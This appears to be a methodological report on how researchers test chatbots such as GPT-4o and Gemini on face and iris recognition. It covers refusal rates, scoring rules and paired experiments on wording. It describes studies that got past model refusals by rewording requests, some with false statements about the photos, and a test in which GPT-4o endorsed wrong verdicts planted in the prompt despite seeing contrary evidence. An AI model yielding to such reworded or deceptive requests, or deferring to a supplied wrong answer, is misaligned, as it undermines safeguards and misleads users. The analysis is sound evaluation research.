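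Farmanifard and Ross conclude that GPT-4 surpassed VeriEye on different-eye pairs from two of the datasets, but they had chosen the pairs that VeriEye scored worst on. Almost any method whose mistakes differ from VeriEye's would look good on such pairs, even if it were far worse on ordinary ones. The same caution applies to a test by Sony and colleagues on surveillance and portrait images from the IJB-S benchmark. They picked 4,000 pairs that the specialised matcher AdaFace performed worst on, and GPT-4o outscored AdaFace on them. AdaFace had misjudged all 2,000 different-person pairs in the selection. Combining the two models' scores on a broader sample of 24,489 pairs didn't improve accuracy.

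Jain, Chandaliya and Sharma (2025), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, also tested GPT-4o on difficult faces, using a collection of child actors aged 6 to 17 and 15 pairs of photographs of children before and after facial surgery. To get past the model's refusals, they reworded their requests to include a false statement about the pictures. In their results section, GPT-4o recognised 92% of the child actors across the years and judged 87% of the surgery pairs correctly, compared with 68% and 40% for DeepFace. The figures in their abstract are different.

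The 92% is hard to interpret because Jain and colleagues only compared each child's first picture with later pictures of the same child, and they don't report a false match rate on pairs of different children. A model that answered "same person" every time would score 100% on this test. A system that can't tell two eight-year-olds apart would be useless for checking identity, even if it reliably recognised each of them.

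GPT-4o's age estimates were off by 1.8 years on average, and 82% were within two years of the true age. Jain and colleagues took the midpoint of each range the model gave. If it answered "8 to 10" for a ten-year-old, they recorded an error of one year, whereas Hassanpour and colleagues would have counted the answer as correct. The age results can't be compared directly because the two studies scored ranges differently and because one tested children while the other tested people of all ages.

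### The missing answer rates

None of the four studies that reworded a refused request reports how often models answered the original wording. Hassanpour and colleagues and DeAndres-Tame and colleagues print a few examples of refusals. Farmanifard and Ross describe repeated refusals without counting them, and Jain and colleagues mention the model's safeguards in general terms. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, noting that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, declined every face image they gave it. They dropped Bard from the study partly for this reason, so their results tables omit a clear finding about default behaviour.

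Datta and colleagues recorded changes in responses between identical tries, so one refusal followed by one answer is poor evidence that the new wording made the difference. Suppose a model refuses half the time, whatever the wording. An evaluator who tries a plain request and then a reworded one will see a refusal followed by an answer in a quarter of cases. If she keeps rewording the request until the model answers, it eventually will, even though the wording has no effect.

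In the larger studies, the reworded requests produced thousands of answers, so rewording probably raised the answer rate, but the size of the increase is unknown. The accuracy score would be the same whether the answer rate rose from 2% to 98% or from 60% to 98%, but the safeguards would have blocked far more of the original requests in the first case.

The answer rate for the reworded request is usually missing as well. The closest evidence that this matters comes from a side experiment by Hassanpour and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to sort small pictures, not of faces, into ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. It scored 70.8% over all the pictures and 83.4% after they removed those it declined to classify because of low resolution, which implies that it left about 15% unanswered. For faces, they published only one version of the score, 95.15% on LFW. If that score covered only answered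 pairs, and GPT-4 had left the same share unanswered, its accuracy over all pairs would have been about 81%.

Sony and colleagues report that GPT-4o declined to judge 221 of their 4,000 hard pairs, which they attribute to uncertainty. They report its accuracy as 74.45% with those pairs counted as errors and 78.80% with them excluded. The count covers only one wording on that set, so it can't show whether a different wording would have changed the answer rate.

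The missing rates also affect comparisons between groups of people. In the test by DeAndres-Tame and colleagues, GPT-4 judged 83.76% of pairs of white women correctly and 65.38% of pairs of Indian women. This large gap is worrying, and much of it may well be a real difference in the model's skill. But the researchers don't report how they handled replies without a usable answer, or whether these were more common for some groups. Unequal refusal rates could have widened the measured gap or hidden part of it.

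Researchers working on related tasks have published refusal rates. A study of inferring personal attributes from photographs reports the rate for each prompt. *PriCBMs* (2026), on recognising private content in images, reports each commercial model's refusal rate beside its scores and omits the scores when the rate exceeds 90%. Even a faithful translation can change the rate. In *MultiPriv*, refusals by GPT-4o and GPT-5 varied with the language of the question and the kind of personal information.

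Each of the four studies therefore shows how well a model performed under the wording its researchers settled on. None of them can show how much the wording affects the score, because that requires testing the same items with at least two wordings.

### When the wording changes the question

Sony and colleagues took 200 pairs of pictures from LFW, half of which AdaFace had judged correctly and half incorrectly, and asked GPT-4o about each pair in three ways. In the first, they named AdaFace, gave its similarity score and verdict, and asked GPT-4o to explain the verdict. In the second, they gave only the score, attributed it to an unnamed face recognition model, and asked for an explanation. In the third, they asked a neutral question about whether the two pictures showed the same person.

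| GPT-4o's correct answers | AdaFace's verdict | Unnamed system's score | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs AdaFace got right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 pairs AdaFace got wrong | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| All 200 pairs | 116 (58%) | 150 (75%) | 200 (100%) |

This difference of 42 percentage points is the largest effect of wording in the five studies, and it didn't depend on getting round a refusal. When the prompt included a wrong verdict, GPT-4o usually agreed with it. Its explanations suggest that it had often detected the evidence against the verdict. For pairs that AdaFace had wrongly matched, GPT-4o frequently listed differences in eye spacing, jaw width or skin texture but still endorsed the match.

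The first wording is a leading question that presupposes the answer and asks for reasons, so a model that gives reasons has done what the user asked. Scoring that reply as a face comparison counts following the request as an error of perception. Sony and colleagues were studying explanations, not accuracy, and they recommend the neutral version. They attribute much of the difference to the mention of AdaFace by name, but the second version dropped both the name and the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

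False statements in a request can also distort the score. An evaluator who includes a false statement about the pictures is asking the model to judge them as if it were true, but marks the reply against the correct answer to the question without that statement. This does not affect the score if the model ignores the statement, but a model that reasons from it may give a sensible answer to the question it received and still be marked wrong.

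Jain and colleagues may have run into this when they gave ten of the surgery pairs to three models. GPT-4o judged eight pairs to show the same individual, xAI's Grok judged seven, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku only two. These counts don't reliably rank the models' skill. Claude often reasoned from the false statement and so treated the two pictures as separate images rather than two views of one child. It might have been worse at comparing faces, or it might have taken the request more literally. The researchers also don't say how many of the pairs really showed the same child, so the counts don't measure accuracy.

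GPT-4 sometimes rejected the false statement. In one of the age examples that Hassanpour and colleagues print, it contradicted the statement and still estimated the person's age correctly, so accepting the statement can't be why it answered. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how many of their scores come from replies that accepted the false statement. Jain and colleagues claim that including the false statement improved accuracy, but they give no figures. If they counted refusals as errors, the improvement could have come entirely from fewer refusals.

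A reworded request can also fail to test biometric ability, even if it contains no false statements. Farmanifard and Ross found that Gemini refused to compare irises until they reworded the request. In an example that they describe as a correct match, Gemini's explanation was that both pictures were near-infrared images of eyes with similar content. That explanation concerns the type of image and would apply equally to two strangers' irises. Gemini also accepted only one image at a time, so the researchers had to merge the pictures, which made the image layout another difference in their comparison with GPT-4.

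In a milder case from Kramer's informal tests, ChatGPT refused to identify people in photographs but answered a reworded request, and it scored 40 out of 40 on a test with celebrities and their lookalikes. In each trial, ChatGPT was given a celebrity's name and two faces and had to choose the celebrity's face. Guessing correctly 40 times in a row is very unlikely, so ChatGPT clearly had some knowledge of what these celebrities looked like. But choosing between two faces for a given name is easier than naming a stranger in a photograph, and the score is little evidence of how well ChatGPT would do the harder task.

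A very low score can be a sign that the model and the evaluator understood a question differently. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of 47 attributes each of 1,000 faces had. It averaged 76.98%, but scored 18.40% on whether the mouth was closed. A model that could not see mouths would score close to chance on this yes-or-no question, whereas reversing all of GPT-4's answers would have given 81.60%. GPT-4 replied with a list of the attributes that were present, so it may have left out closed mouths as too ordinary to mention and had each omission scored as a "no".

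### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of any of the five studies on a commercial model from 2026. The closest recent work, *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026), covers a different trait and older models. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of forehead images, 50 showing the same person and 450 showing different people. Their request led the models through a series of steps, from assessing image quality to comparing the creases. GPT-4o had the lowest equal error rate of the three, at 18.22%, while a model built for foreheads reached 8.30%. The researchers report that the structured request gave more consistent answers than generic ones, but a result on forehead creases can't be applied to whole faces.

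Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, who also worked on the Hassanpour study, later tested open-weight models on the same face sets. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025), they asked each model the same plain yes-or-no question about 6,000 pairs per set. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 93.28% on LFW, close to GPT-4's results in 2024, and 86.93% on CFP-FP. On AgeDB pairs photographed 30 years apart, it scored only 66.03%.

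These results show that a plain request can be enough to get a model to answer. If non-answers counted as errors, Qwen2-VL-7B refused at most 6.72% of the LFW pairs, far below the refusal rates for a Qwen2-VL model in *VISTA*. Rewording requests to avoid refusals is unlikely to fix some other failures. LLaVA-v1.5-7b scored exactly 50% on all six sets in the main comparison, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every pair.

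Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the licences of the face sets didn't allow them to send the images to outside companies. Sony and colleagues rely on the terms of the commercial interfaces, under which the companies don't use submitted data for training unless the customer agrees. Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*. The people in their iris images signed consent forms that forbid passing the data to third parties, and the researchers argue that nobody can guarantee this unless the company signs a data-sharing agreement. Their university had one with Google, so they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they ran a Llama model on their own machines. If other groups follow the same rule, they will be able to test few commercial models.

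Piland and colleagues gave each model eight truthful versions of a request to detect fake or abnormal irises, using the same 224 images each time. Some versions were a single short question, while others explained what an examiner should look for or added descriptions by people who had inspected irises. With expert-informed requests, Gemini outperformed both human examiners and a specialised program. The longer versions gave the models information about the task, so the improvement comes from better instructions and can't be used to estimate the effect of getting past a refusal.

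## Separating refusals from wrong answers

To calculate an answer rate, an evaluator must first decide whether each reply counts as an answer. This is easy when a model says that two photographs show the same person, or that it can't help with the request. Many replies do neither, and the rule the evaluator uses to classify them can change the score by several points.

### Sorting the replies

Five categories cover nearly everything a model might say to a face verification question.

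| Category | Typical reply | What it tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scorable answer | "These are different people." | How well the model compares faces |
| Hedged answer | "They look alike, but I can't be certain." | Something about ability, depending on the scoring rule |
| Refusal | "I can't compare faces, for privacy reasons." | How the model behaves, but not how skilled it is |
| Claim that the image does not show enough | "The second face is too blurred." | Possibly that the picture really is too poor |
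| Unusable format | A blank reply, or one that breaks off before the verdict | Usually that something went wrong in the test |

Some replies fit two categories, so the evaluator needs a written rule before she starts. A sensible rule is to classify each reply by the judgement it commits to. For example, a privacy warning followed by a statement that the faces match counts as an answer.

Refusals are hardest to distinguish from claims that the image does not show enough, because the stated reason may not be the real one. An evaluator can check by sending sharp and blurred copies of the same image pairs. If replies citing poor image quality are equally common for both, quality is probably not the cause, and the evaluator should treat those replies as refusals. If they come mainly with the blurred copies, they may well be correct, and people need to look at the images and judge whether anyone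 could have answered.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows how refusals can be counted as wrong answers. The researchers gave models photographs that people had posted on Reddit and asked for personal facts about the poster, such as sex, age and income. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it cited safety concerns. Under the request used for the main results, Google's Gemini-Pro refused 4.6% of the time and scored 52.3% on sex, which is close to chance. The researchers found that it often replied that nobody could infer a person's sex from a picture with no person in it. They attributed the low score to limited ability, even though in those replies the model had declined to guess.

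Gemini's score on marital status also suggests that replies with no guess were counted as wrong. The researchers scored the question as partner or no partner, and Gemini got 7 of 26 right (26.9%), while random guessing would get about 13. A strong bias towards one answer could produce such a low score, but so could many replies with no guess.

It is debatable whether Gemini was wrong to decline to answer. The researchers labelled an attribute only when they could infer it themselves, sometimes with the help of web searches, so by their standard each picture contained enough information. But they checked these inferences by keeping the ones that fitted the poster's last 100 comments, which is a weaker test than asking the poster, so there is a reasonable case for a model declining to infer a stranger's sex from a picture of a kitchen.

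Unusable formats are easier to deal with, since the evaluator can often recover the answer. Tömekçe and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite untidy replies into a standard layout. However, they worded their instructions as if every reply contained a guess, so GPT-4 could invent one when a reply had none.

Format can also lower a score when refusals are rare. CogAgent-VQA, an open-weight model with few safeguards, scored 66.4% on a short request and 55.2% on the longer one that the researchers wrote for commercial models. They found that weaker models struggled to follow complex formats. InternVL-Chat, which is better at following instructions, rose from 50.4% on the short request to 59.2% on the long one. CogAgent-VQA therefore led by 16 points on the short request and trailed by 4 on the long one, so an evaluator who used only one request would have badly misjudged the difference between the models.

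### Graders and hedged answers

Human and model graders are most likely to disagree about hedged answers. When a reply lists similarities between two faces without reaching a firm conclusion, a person may record no answer, while a model may record a match because most of the text describes similarities. Hassanpour and colleagues had GPT-4 grade its own replies and did not report how often a human grader would have agreed.

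Human graders have biases as well. A grader who knows the correct answer may read "they look alike" as a yes when two photographs show the same person, but as a mere observation when the photographs show different people. The evaluator should therefore hide the correct answers from whoever sorts the replies.

The treatment of hedges affects the two error rates in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives these replies to 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs:

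| Reply | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "same" | 80 | 5 |
| Clear "different" | 5 | 85 |
| Hedged, leaning towards "same" | 15 | 10 |

The evaluator could count each hedged answer as "same", since it leans that way. She could count it as "different", since it doesn't clearly state a match. Or she could leave hedged answers out.

| Rule for hedged answers | False match rate | False non-match rate | Accuracy |
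|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "same" | 15% | 5% | 90% |
| Count as "different" | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Leave out | 5.6% | 5.9% | 94.3% |

All three rows are based on the same 200 replies. The false match rate triples between the most and least favourable scoring rules, and the false non-match rate quadruples. If different graders scored two models, someone comparing the results could easily mistake the effect of the scoring rules for a difference in skill.

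A high overall rate of agreement between graders can hide frequent disagreement on hedged replies, so it is better to calculate agreement on those separately. For example, two graders might sort 1,000 replies, of which 900 are clear and 100 are hedged. If they agree on all the clear replies but only 60 of the hedged ones, their overall agreement is 96%, even though they agree on only 60% of the replies that needed judgement.

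Tömekçe and colleagues combined the two kinds of grader. For occupations and places, where a model can answer in free text, GPT-4 first judged whether the guess matched the label, and the researchers then checked every decision. This is safer than relying on GPT-4 alone, although people who have already seen its decision may be inclined to accept it. The researchers don't report how often they overruled GPT-4.

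A lenient scoring rule can also inflate accuracy even when the grading is carefully checked. Under its instructions, GPT-4 classes a guess of New York as a less precise version of the right answer when the person lives in Los Angeles, because both are in the United States, and the main accuracy figures count less precise answers as correct. GPT-4V got 87.0% of home locations right by that rule, but 58.4% at the level of city or state. Letting the model enlarge parts of the picture added 6.5 points to the stricter figure and nothing to the looser one, so the looser rule would have hidden the improvement.

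### Answer rate times accuracy

Once she has sorted the replies, the evaluator can split the score into two parts. Let *N* be the number of test items, *S* the number of scorable answers and *C* the number of correct ones. Then

*C*/*N* = (*S*/*N*) × (*C*/*S*)

because *S* cancels. In words, overall accuracy equals the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered items. If a model gives scorable answers to 600 of 1,000 pairs and gets 540 of those right, its answer rate is 60%, its accuracy on answered items is 90%, and its overall accuracy is 54%.

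A model that answered 900 pairs and got 540 right would also have an overall accuracy of 54%. But its accuracy on answered items would be only 60%, and since guessing gets half of such pairs right, it would be fairly poor at comparing faces. A reader who sees only the overall figure can't tell this model from one that compares faces well but often refuses.

The formula holds for any definition of an answer, as long as the evaluator uses the same one for both the answer rate and the accuracy. If hedged replies count towards the answer rate, for example, they must also be in the denominator of the accuracy.

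### Three requests for the same 554 facts

Tömekçe and colleagues published both refusal rates and accuracy for GPT-4V under three versions of a request, which lets readers separate refusals from wrong answers in their results. Their 554 labels cover sex, age, income, education, occupation, marital status, where the person who posted the picture lives, and where the picture was taken.

Most of the pictures show no person. Only 54 labels, or 9.7%, come from pictures that show any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V scored 88.9% on those labels and 76.4% on the rest, but 31 of the 54 concern sex or age, so the mix of questions may explain some of the gap. The results are useful here as an example of method but provide almost no evidence about face recognition.

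The plain request asked directly for the attribute. The first reworded request framed the task to avoid a refusal, and the final version added advice on how to reason and what to look for.

| Request | Refused | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.5% | 20.6% | 45.3% |
| First reworded | 1.2% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Final | 0% | 77.6% | 77.6% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the researchers scored refusals as wrong, although they don't state this outright. They call the figure "overall accuracy", and they suspect that safety training explains why the plain request scored so badly on attributes such as sex and age, which makes sense only if refusals lower the score. If they left refusals out instead, accuracy on answered items would have risen even more, from 20.6% to about 76%.

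Overall accuracy rose by 55.4 points between the plain request and the first reworded one. Overall accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered items, and both increased. Part of the gain came from the higher answer rate alone, part from the higher accuracy on answered items alone, and the rest from the product of the two increases.

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
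|---|---|---|
| More answers, at the old accuracy | 53.3% × 45.3% | 24.1 |
| Better answers, at the old answer rate | 45.5% × 31.6% | 14.4 |
| Corner, which needs both changes | 53.3% × 31.6% | 16.9 |

The corner can't be attributed to either cause alone. Splitting it evenly assigns about 33 points to answering more often and 23 to answering better, but the even split is a convention, not a result of the data. Other splits would put the share due to answering more often anywhere from 24 to 41 points.

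A different calculation avoids that choice. Under the plain request, GPT-4V got 20.6% of the labels right and refused 54.5%. If it had answered every refused item correctly, it would have scored 75.1%. Both reworded requests scored higher than that, so GPT-4V must have corrected some answers it had previously got wrong, and fewer refusals alone can't explain the gain.

The first reworded request scored only 0.9 points, or about five labels, above 75.1%. But 75.1% is an extreme case that assumes GPT-4V would have answered all 302 refused questions correctly. If it had answered them as accurately as it answered questions under the first reworded request, the plain request would have reached about 62.5%, and better answers would account for the remaining gap of more than 13 points.

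### Why the answers improved

The figures don't show that the rewording made GPT-4V better at reading pictures. Under the plain request, it answered about 252 labels and got 114 right and 138 wrong. The refusal rate counts only replies that cite safety, so some of the 138 may have been replies that the picture did not show enough. If 90 of them were, GPT-4V made only 162 guesses and got 70% of them right, not far below its accuracy after the rewording. In that case, most of the apparent improvement would come from a greater willingness to guess.

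The scoring may also have raised the measured accuracy. The reworded requests asked for up to three guesses, and the researchers don't say which guess they scored. If they counted any correct guess, accuracy could have risen with no change in the model's best guess.

The breakdown by attribute gives some evidence that, under the plain request, GPT-4V did not refuse the easy questions and answer the hardest ones. It scored worst under that request on sex, age, education, marital status and income. These five categories seem slightly harder than the other three, since under the final version GPT-4V got about 266 of their 354 labels right (75%), compared with 164 of 200 (82%) in the others. If refusals caused the poor results in the five, the questions GPT-4V did answer came disproportionately from the easier categories. Its accuracy on the answered questions should then have been somewhat above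 average, but it was only 45%.

However, the categories are broad, and the five include both the easiest attribute (sex, at 94.5%) and the hardest (income, at 46.3%). With item-by-item records, an evaluator could settle the question by taking the labels that GPT-4V answered under the plain request and checking its accuracy on those same labels after the rewording.

The researchers ran their main tests at a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. To check whether the final version's score was stable, they also ran it at higher temperatures, which add randomness. Three runs at 0.2 scored 76.2%, 77.1% and 77.8%, and one at 0.4 scored 77.3%. All four scores are above the 75.1% ceiling for the plain request, so a lucky run of the final version doesn't explain its lead.

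The final version scored 1.6 points higher than the first reworded request, a difference of about nine labels. The best and worst of the three runs at 0.2 differed by the same amount, so the extra advice on reasoning may have helped slightly or not at all.

Tömekçe and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 81.1% for the final score. The interval treats the 554 labels as independent, but one picture can supply several labels, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger. The 54.5% for the plain request comes from a single pass through the data. Repeat runs would matter most for this request, because OpenAI's image model often granted a request it had just refused in the tests by Datta and colleagues.

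### Bounds for unanswered items

The 75.1% ceiling is a worst-case bound, which an evaluator can calculate for any test with missing answers. If the model had answered every item, its accuracy would have been between the score that counts all non-answers as wrong and the score that counts them all as right. The width of this range is the share of items without an answer.

| Test of GPT-4 or GPT-4V | Unanswered | Lower bound | Upper bound |
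|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes, plain request | 54.5% | 20.6% | 75.1% |
| Personal attributes, first reworded request | 1.2% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Ten-class picture sorting (CIFAR-10) | 15.1% | 70.8% | 85.9% |

The bounds don't depend on why the model declined, so they are wide when refusals are common. For OpenAI's identification test of GPT-4V, they run from 0% to at least 98%. The bounds hold only if the request stays the same. A different wording can change the answers the model already gave, as it did for GPT-4V, and the score can then exceed the upper bound.

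Many researchers skip the bounds and report accuracy on answered items as if it were the model's ability. The error this introduces has a simple form. Let *a* be the accuracy on answered items, *u* the accuracy the model would have had on the unanswered ones, and *r* the share unanswered. The accuracy with everything answered is (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *u*, so accuracy on answered items is too high by

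*r* × (*a* − *u*)

Suppose a model leaves 40% of pairs unanswered and gets 90% of the others right. If the unanswered pairs are harder and it would have got 70% of them right, its accuracy on all pairs would be 82%, 8 points below the reported 90%. If they are easier and it would have got 95% of them right, its accuracy on all pairs would be 92%, 2 points above the reported figure. The reported accuracy matches the accuracy on all pairs only when the unanswered pairs are about as difficult as the rest or when there are very few of them.

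GPT-4 probably declined the harder items when Hassanpour and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its score rose from 70.8% to 83.4% when they excluded the pictures it had declined as too low in resolution. Every CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, but that may well have been too few pixels to make out the object in the pictures it declined.

If GPT-4 had guessed at random on the questions it didn't answer, it would have got one in ten of them right and scored about 72% overall. If it had answered them as accurately as the rest, it would have scored 83.4%. Its accuracy on the whole set is probably between the two.

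Policy refusals may have the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4V refused more often when a picture contained more facial information. If a model refuses clear faces and answers blurred ones, it skips the easier pairs, so its accuracy on the rest understates its skill.

The main reason to count refusals separately from claims that the image does not show enough is that the two can bias measured accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 90% of answered pairs right, refuses 20% of all pairs because the faces are clear, and declines another 20% because they are blurred. If it would have got 98% of the clear pairs and 70% of the blurred ones right, its accuracy on all pairs would be 87.6%. Leaving out the blurred pairs raises the reported accuracy by 4 points, and leaving out the clear pairs lowers it by 1.6. An evaluator who saw only the net difference of 2.4 points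 would underestimate the first bias and miss the second.

### The parallel with failure to acquire

Testers of fingerprint readers and face scanners have long had a similar problem. A finger may be too wet to scan, or an image of a face too dark, which leaves the device with nothing to compare. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), calls this a failure to acquire. The standard also distinguishes the false match and false non-match rates, which concern single comparisons, from the false accept and false reject rates, which concern the decision at the end of a transaction.

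The formulas linking them appear in an older guide by Mansfield and Wayman (2002), *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*. For a system that accepts a person after one successful match and makes a single comparison, they reduce to

false accept rate = FMR × (1 − FTA)

false reject rate = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

where FMR is the false match rate, FNMR the false non-match rate and FTA the failure-to-acquire rate. An impostor gets in only if the scan works and then wrongly matches. A genuine user is turned away if the scan fails, or if it works and wrongly fails to match.

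An evaluator can use a model's refusal rate in place of the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA). If the model has a false match rate of 5%, a false non-match rate of 10% and a refusal rate of 40%, its false accept rate is 3% and its false reject rate is 46%. The refusals make the model look safer against impostors and far worse for genuine users, although its ability to compare faces has not changed.

This convention differs from counting every refusal as wrong. In the biometric formulas, a refused pair of strangers is a correct outcome, because the impostor did not get in. For equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the same model gives three quite different results:

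| | Answered pairs only | Refusal treated as a rejection | Refusal counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on different-person pairs | 5% | 3% | 43% |
| Errors on same-person pairs | 10% | 46% | 46% |
| Correct overall | 92.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% |

Biometric testers use more than one convention. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies devices for logging in and checking identity under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). These rules count a genuine user as falsely rejected if every attempt in a transaction fails to capture a usable sample. But laboratories must leave such failures out of the false accept rate, because they calculate it afterwards from stored samples and a failed capture provides none. Under FIDO's rules, the model in the example would have a false accept rate of 5% and still have a false reject rate of 46%. FIDO's most lenient limit on false rejections is 7%, so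 the refusals alone would disqualify the model.

Mansfield and Wayman advise biometric testers to record every attempt, including failures to acquire, and to exclude data only for reasons fixed in advance and unrelated to the comparison scores. NIST uses a separate table to report the records that a fingerprint system failed to process, so readers can see these failures before looking at the matching errors. Evaluators of chat models could record and report refusals in the same way with almost no extra work.

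### Where the parallel fails

A failure to acquire usually means that something was wrong with the sample, whereas a policy refusal can occur even when the images are perfect. In this respect, a model's claim that an image does not show enough is closer to a failure to acquire than a policy refusal is. Mansfield and Wayman note that stricter quality control increases failures to acquire but reduces matching errors, because it removes poor samples. Stricter refusal training may not reduce matching errors, and it would increase them if it removed the clearest faces.

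The formulas also use one failure rate for both genuine users and impostors. This is reasonable for a scanner, which fails before it compares anything. A chat model receives both photographs at once, so whether they match could affect whether it refuses. Suppose it refuses 60% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs, for an average of 40%. With the same error rates as before, the false accept rate becomes 4% and the false reject rate 64%. The evaluator should therefore measure refusals separately for the two kinds of pair and use the appropriate rate in each formula.

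Repeated attempts also change the error rates. If a model has a 40% chance of refusing each request, and a user asks up to five times and stops at the first answer, only about 1% of pairs remain unanswered. The false reject rate then falls from 46% to 11%, and the false accept rate rises from 3% to almost 5%. Scanners allow retries too, but testers fix the number in advance, whereas a chatbot user can keep asking and change the wording.

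That makes the lower false accept rate a poor measure of security. ISO/IEC's standard explicitly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system, and the false accept rates in Mansfield and Wayman and in FIDO cover only impostors who make no special effort. A person who wants an answer from a model that refuses has good reason to make an effort. If she finds a wording that the model always answers, the false accept rate returns to 5%.

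Finally, a chatbot's refusal has no built-in consequence, unlike a failed scan at a locked door, which leaves the door locked. Mansfield and Wayman discuss systems in which people claim *not* to be enrolled, such as a check that nobody registers twice for the same benefit. In these systems, a failure to acquire may let a false claim through, depending on the policy. If an agency used a chat model for that check and approved applications whenever the model declined to compare the faces, each refusal on a true duplicate would be a false accept. If the model refused 40% of those comparisons, at least 40% of the people registering a second time would get through.

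## Testing whether a difference comes from the wording

If a model scores 62% on face verification under one wording and 70% under another, the difference may come from the wording, from chance, from a scoring rule that favors one kind of reply, or from a model update between the two runs. The four studies that reworded a refused request can't separate these causes, but an evaluator who plans the comparison in advance can separate them with a fairly simple experiment.

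### Designing the experiment

Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes several truthful wordings of the same request, perhaps six. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires them to share the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning requested and the scoring method. For face comparison, this also means that no version includes a false statement about the pictures and any stated purpose appears in every version or in none.

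A second person should check that the wordings are equivalent. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase the instructions for two benchmarks, then checked the paraphrases by hand and rejected about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for the other.

The evaluator then tries every wording with every setting of the other factors that might affect the score.

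| Factor | Example settings |
|---|---|
| Wording | Six truthful paraphrases |
| Answer format | A verdict only; a verdict with reasons |
| Image layout | Two separate images; both faces in one image |
| System instruction | None; the one the product uses |
| Model version | Current; previous |

Layout matters because GPT-4 became much less accurate when DeAndres-Tame and colleagues put twelve pairs in one image. Every condition should use the same face pairs, so that an easier set can't favour one wording. The evaluator should also send the requests in random order. If she ran one wording on Monday and another on Friday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday would look like an effect of wording.

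The table gives 96 combinations. With 200 pairs and five repeats of each request, the full experiment would need 96,000 requests. A smaller plan is to run all six wordings on every pair with the other factors fixed, which takes 6,000 requests, and to vary the other factors on a small subset.

Repeating each prompt separates the effect of the wording from random variation between replies. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that using a single reply per prompt mixes the two, which can make wording look more important than it is.

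Finally, the evaluator needs a control task that has nothing to do with biometrics. She could ask whether two photographs show the same building, and change only the words that refer to people. Hypothetical results might look like this:

| Correct, out of all pairs | Wording A | Wording B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 62% | 70% | +8 points |
| Buildings | 81% | 83% | +2 points |

If the model is about equally sensitive to wording on both tasks, roughly 2 of the 8 points reflect general sensitivity to wording and the other 6 are specific to faces. Refusals are a likely explanation for the 6 points, but the evaluator has to check the answer rates to confirm this. The control task should be about as hard as the face task. If the model recognises 99% of buildings under every wording, it has little room to improve, so the control would not reveal any general sensitivity.

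### Comparing two wordings on the same items

Because both wordings use the same pairs, the evaluator can see which pairs changed outcome. This table gives invented results for 1,000 face pairs, with one reply to each wording:

| | B right | B wrong | B no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 540 | 30 | 50 | 620 |
| A wrong | 26 | 44 | 10 | 80 |
| A no answer | 134 | 26 | 140 | 300 |
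| Total | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is 62% under wording A and 70% under wording B. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It uses only the pairs in which the answer was correct under only one wording, since the rest don't contribute to the gap. If the wordings were equally good, about half of those pairs would be correct under A and half under B.

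Let *b* be the number that favour A and *c* the number that favour B. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when the wordings are equally good. With fewer than about 25 changed pairs, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer.

For overall accuracy, 80 pairs favour A: the 30 that B got wrong and the 50 that it left unanswered. Another 160 favour B. The statistic is 80² / 240, or 26.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The evaluator can then apply the same test to answering and to accuracy separately:

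| What the test compares | Favour A | Favour B | Statistic | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with non-answers counted as wrong | 80 | 160 | 26.7 | Below 0.1% |
| Gave an answer | 60 | 160 | 45.5 | Below 0.1% |
| Right, on the 640 pairs answered both times | 30 | 26 | 0.3 | 59% |

The model clearly answered more pairs under wording B, but there is no sign that this wording made its answers more accurate. The 95% confidence interval in the last row runs from about 3 points in favour of A to 2 points in favour of B, so a small difference in accuracy remains possible. That row also covers only pairs that the model answered under both wordings, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

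If the evaluator queries each pair several times, she should average the results for each pair under each wording and then test the differences between those averages. Treating five replies about one pair as five separate pairs would greatly overstate the evidence. Running the same wording twice also helps, because it shows how many outcomes change when the wording stays the same.

Six wordings allow 15 comparisons. Even if all six were equally good, each comparison would have a 5% chance of appearing significant, so the evaluator should name the most important comparison in advance.

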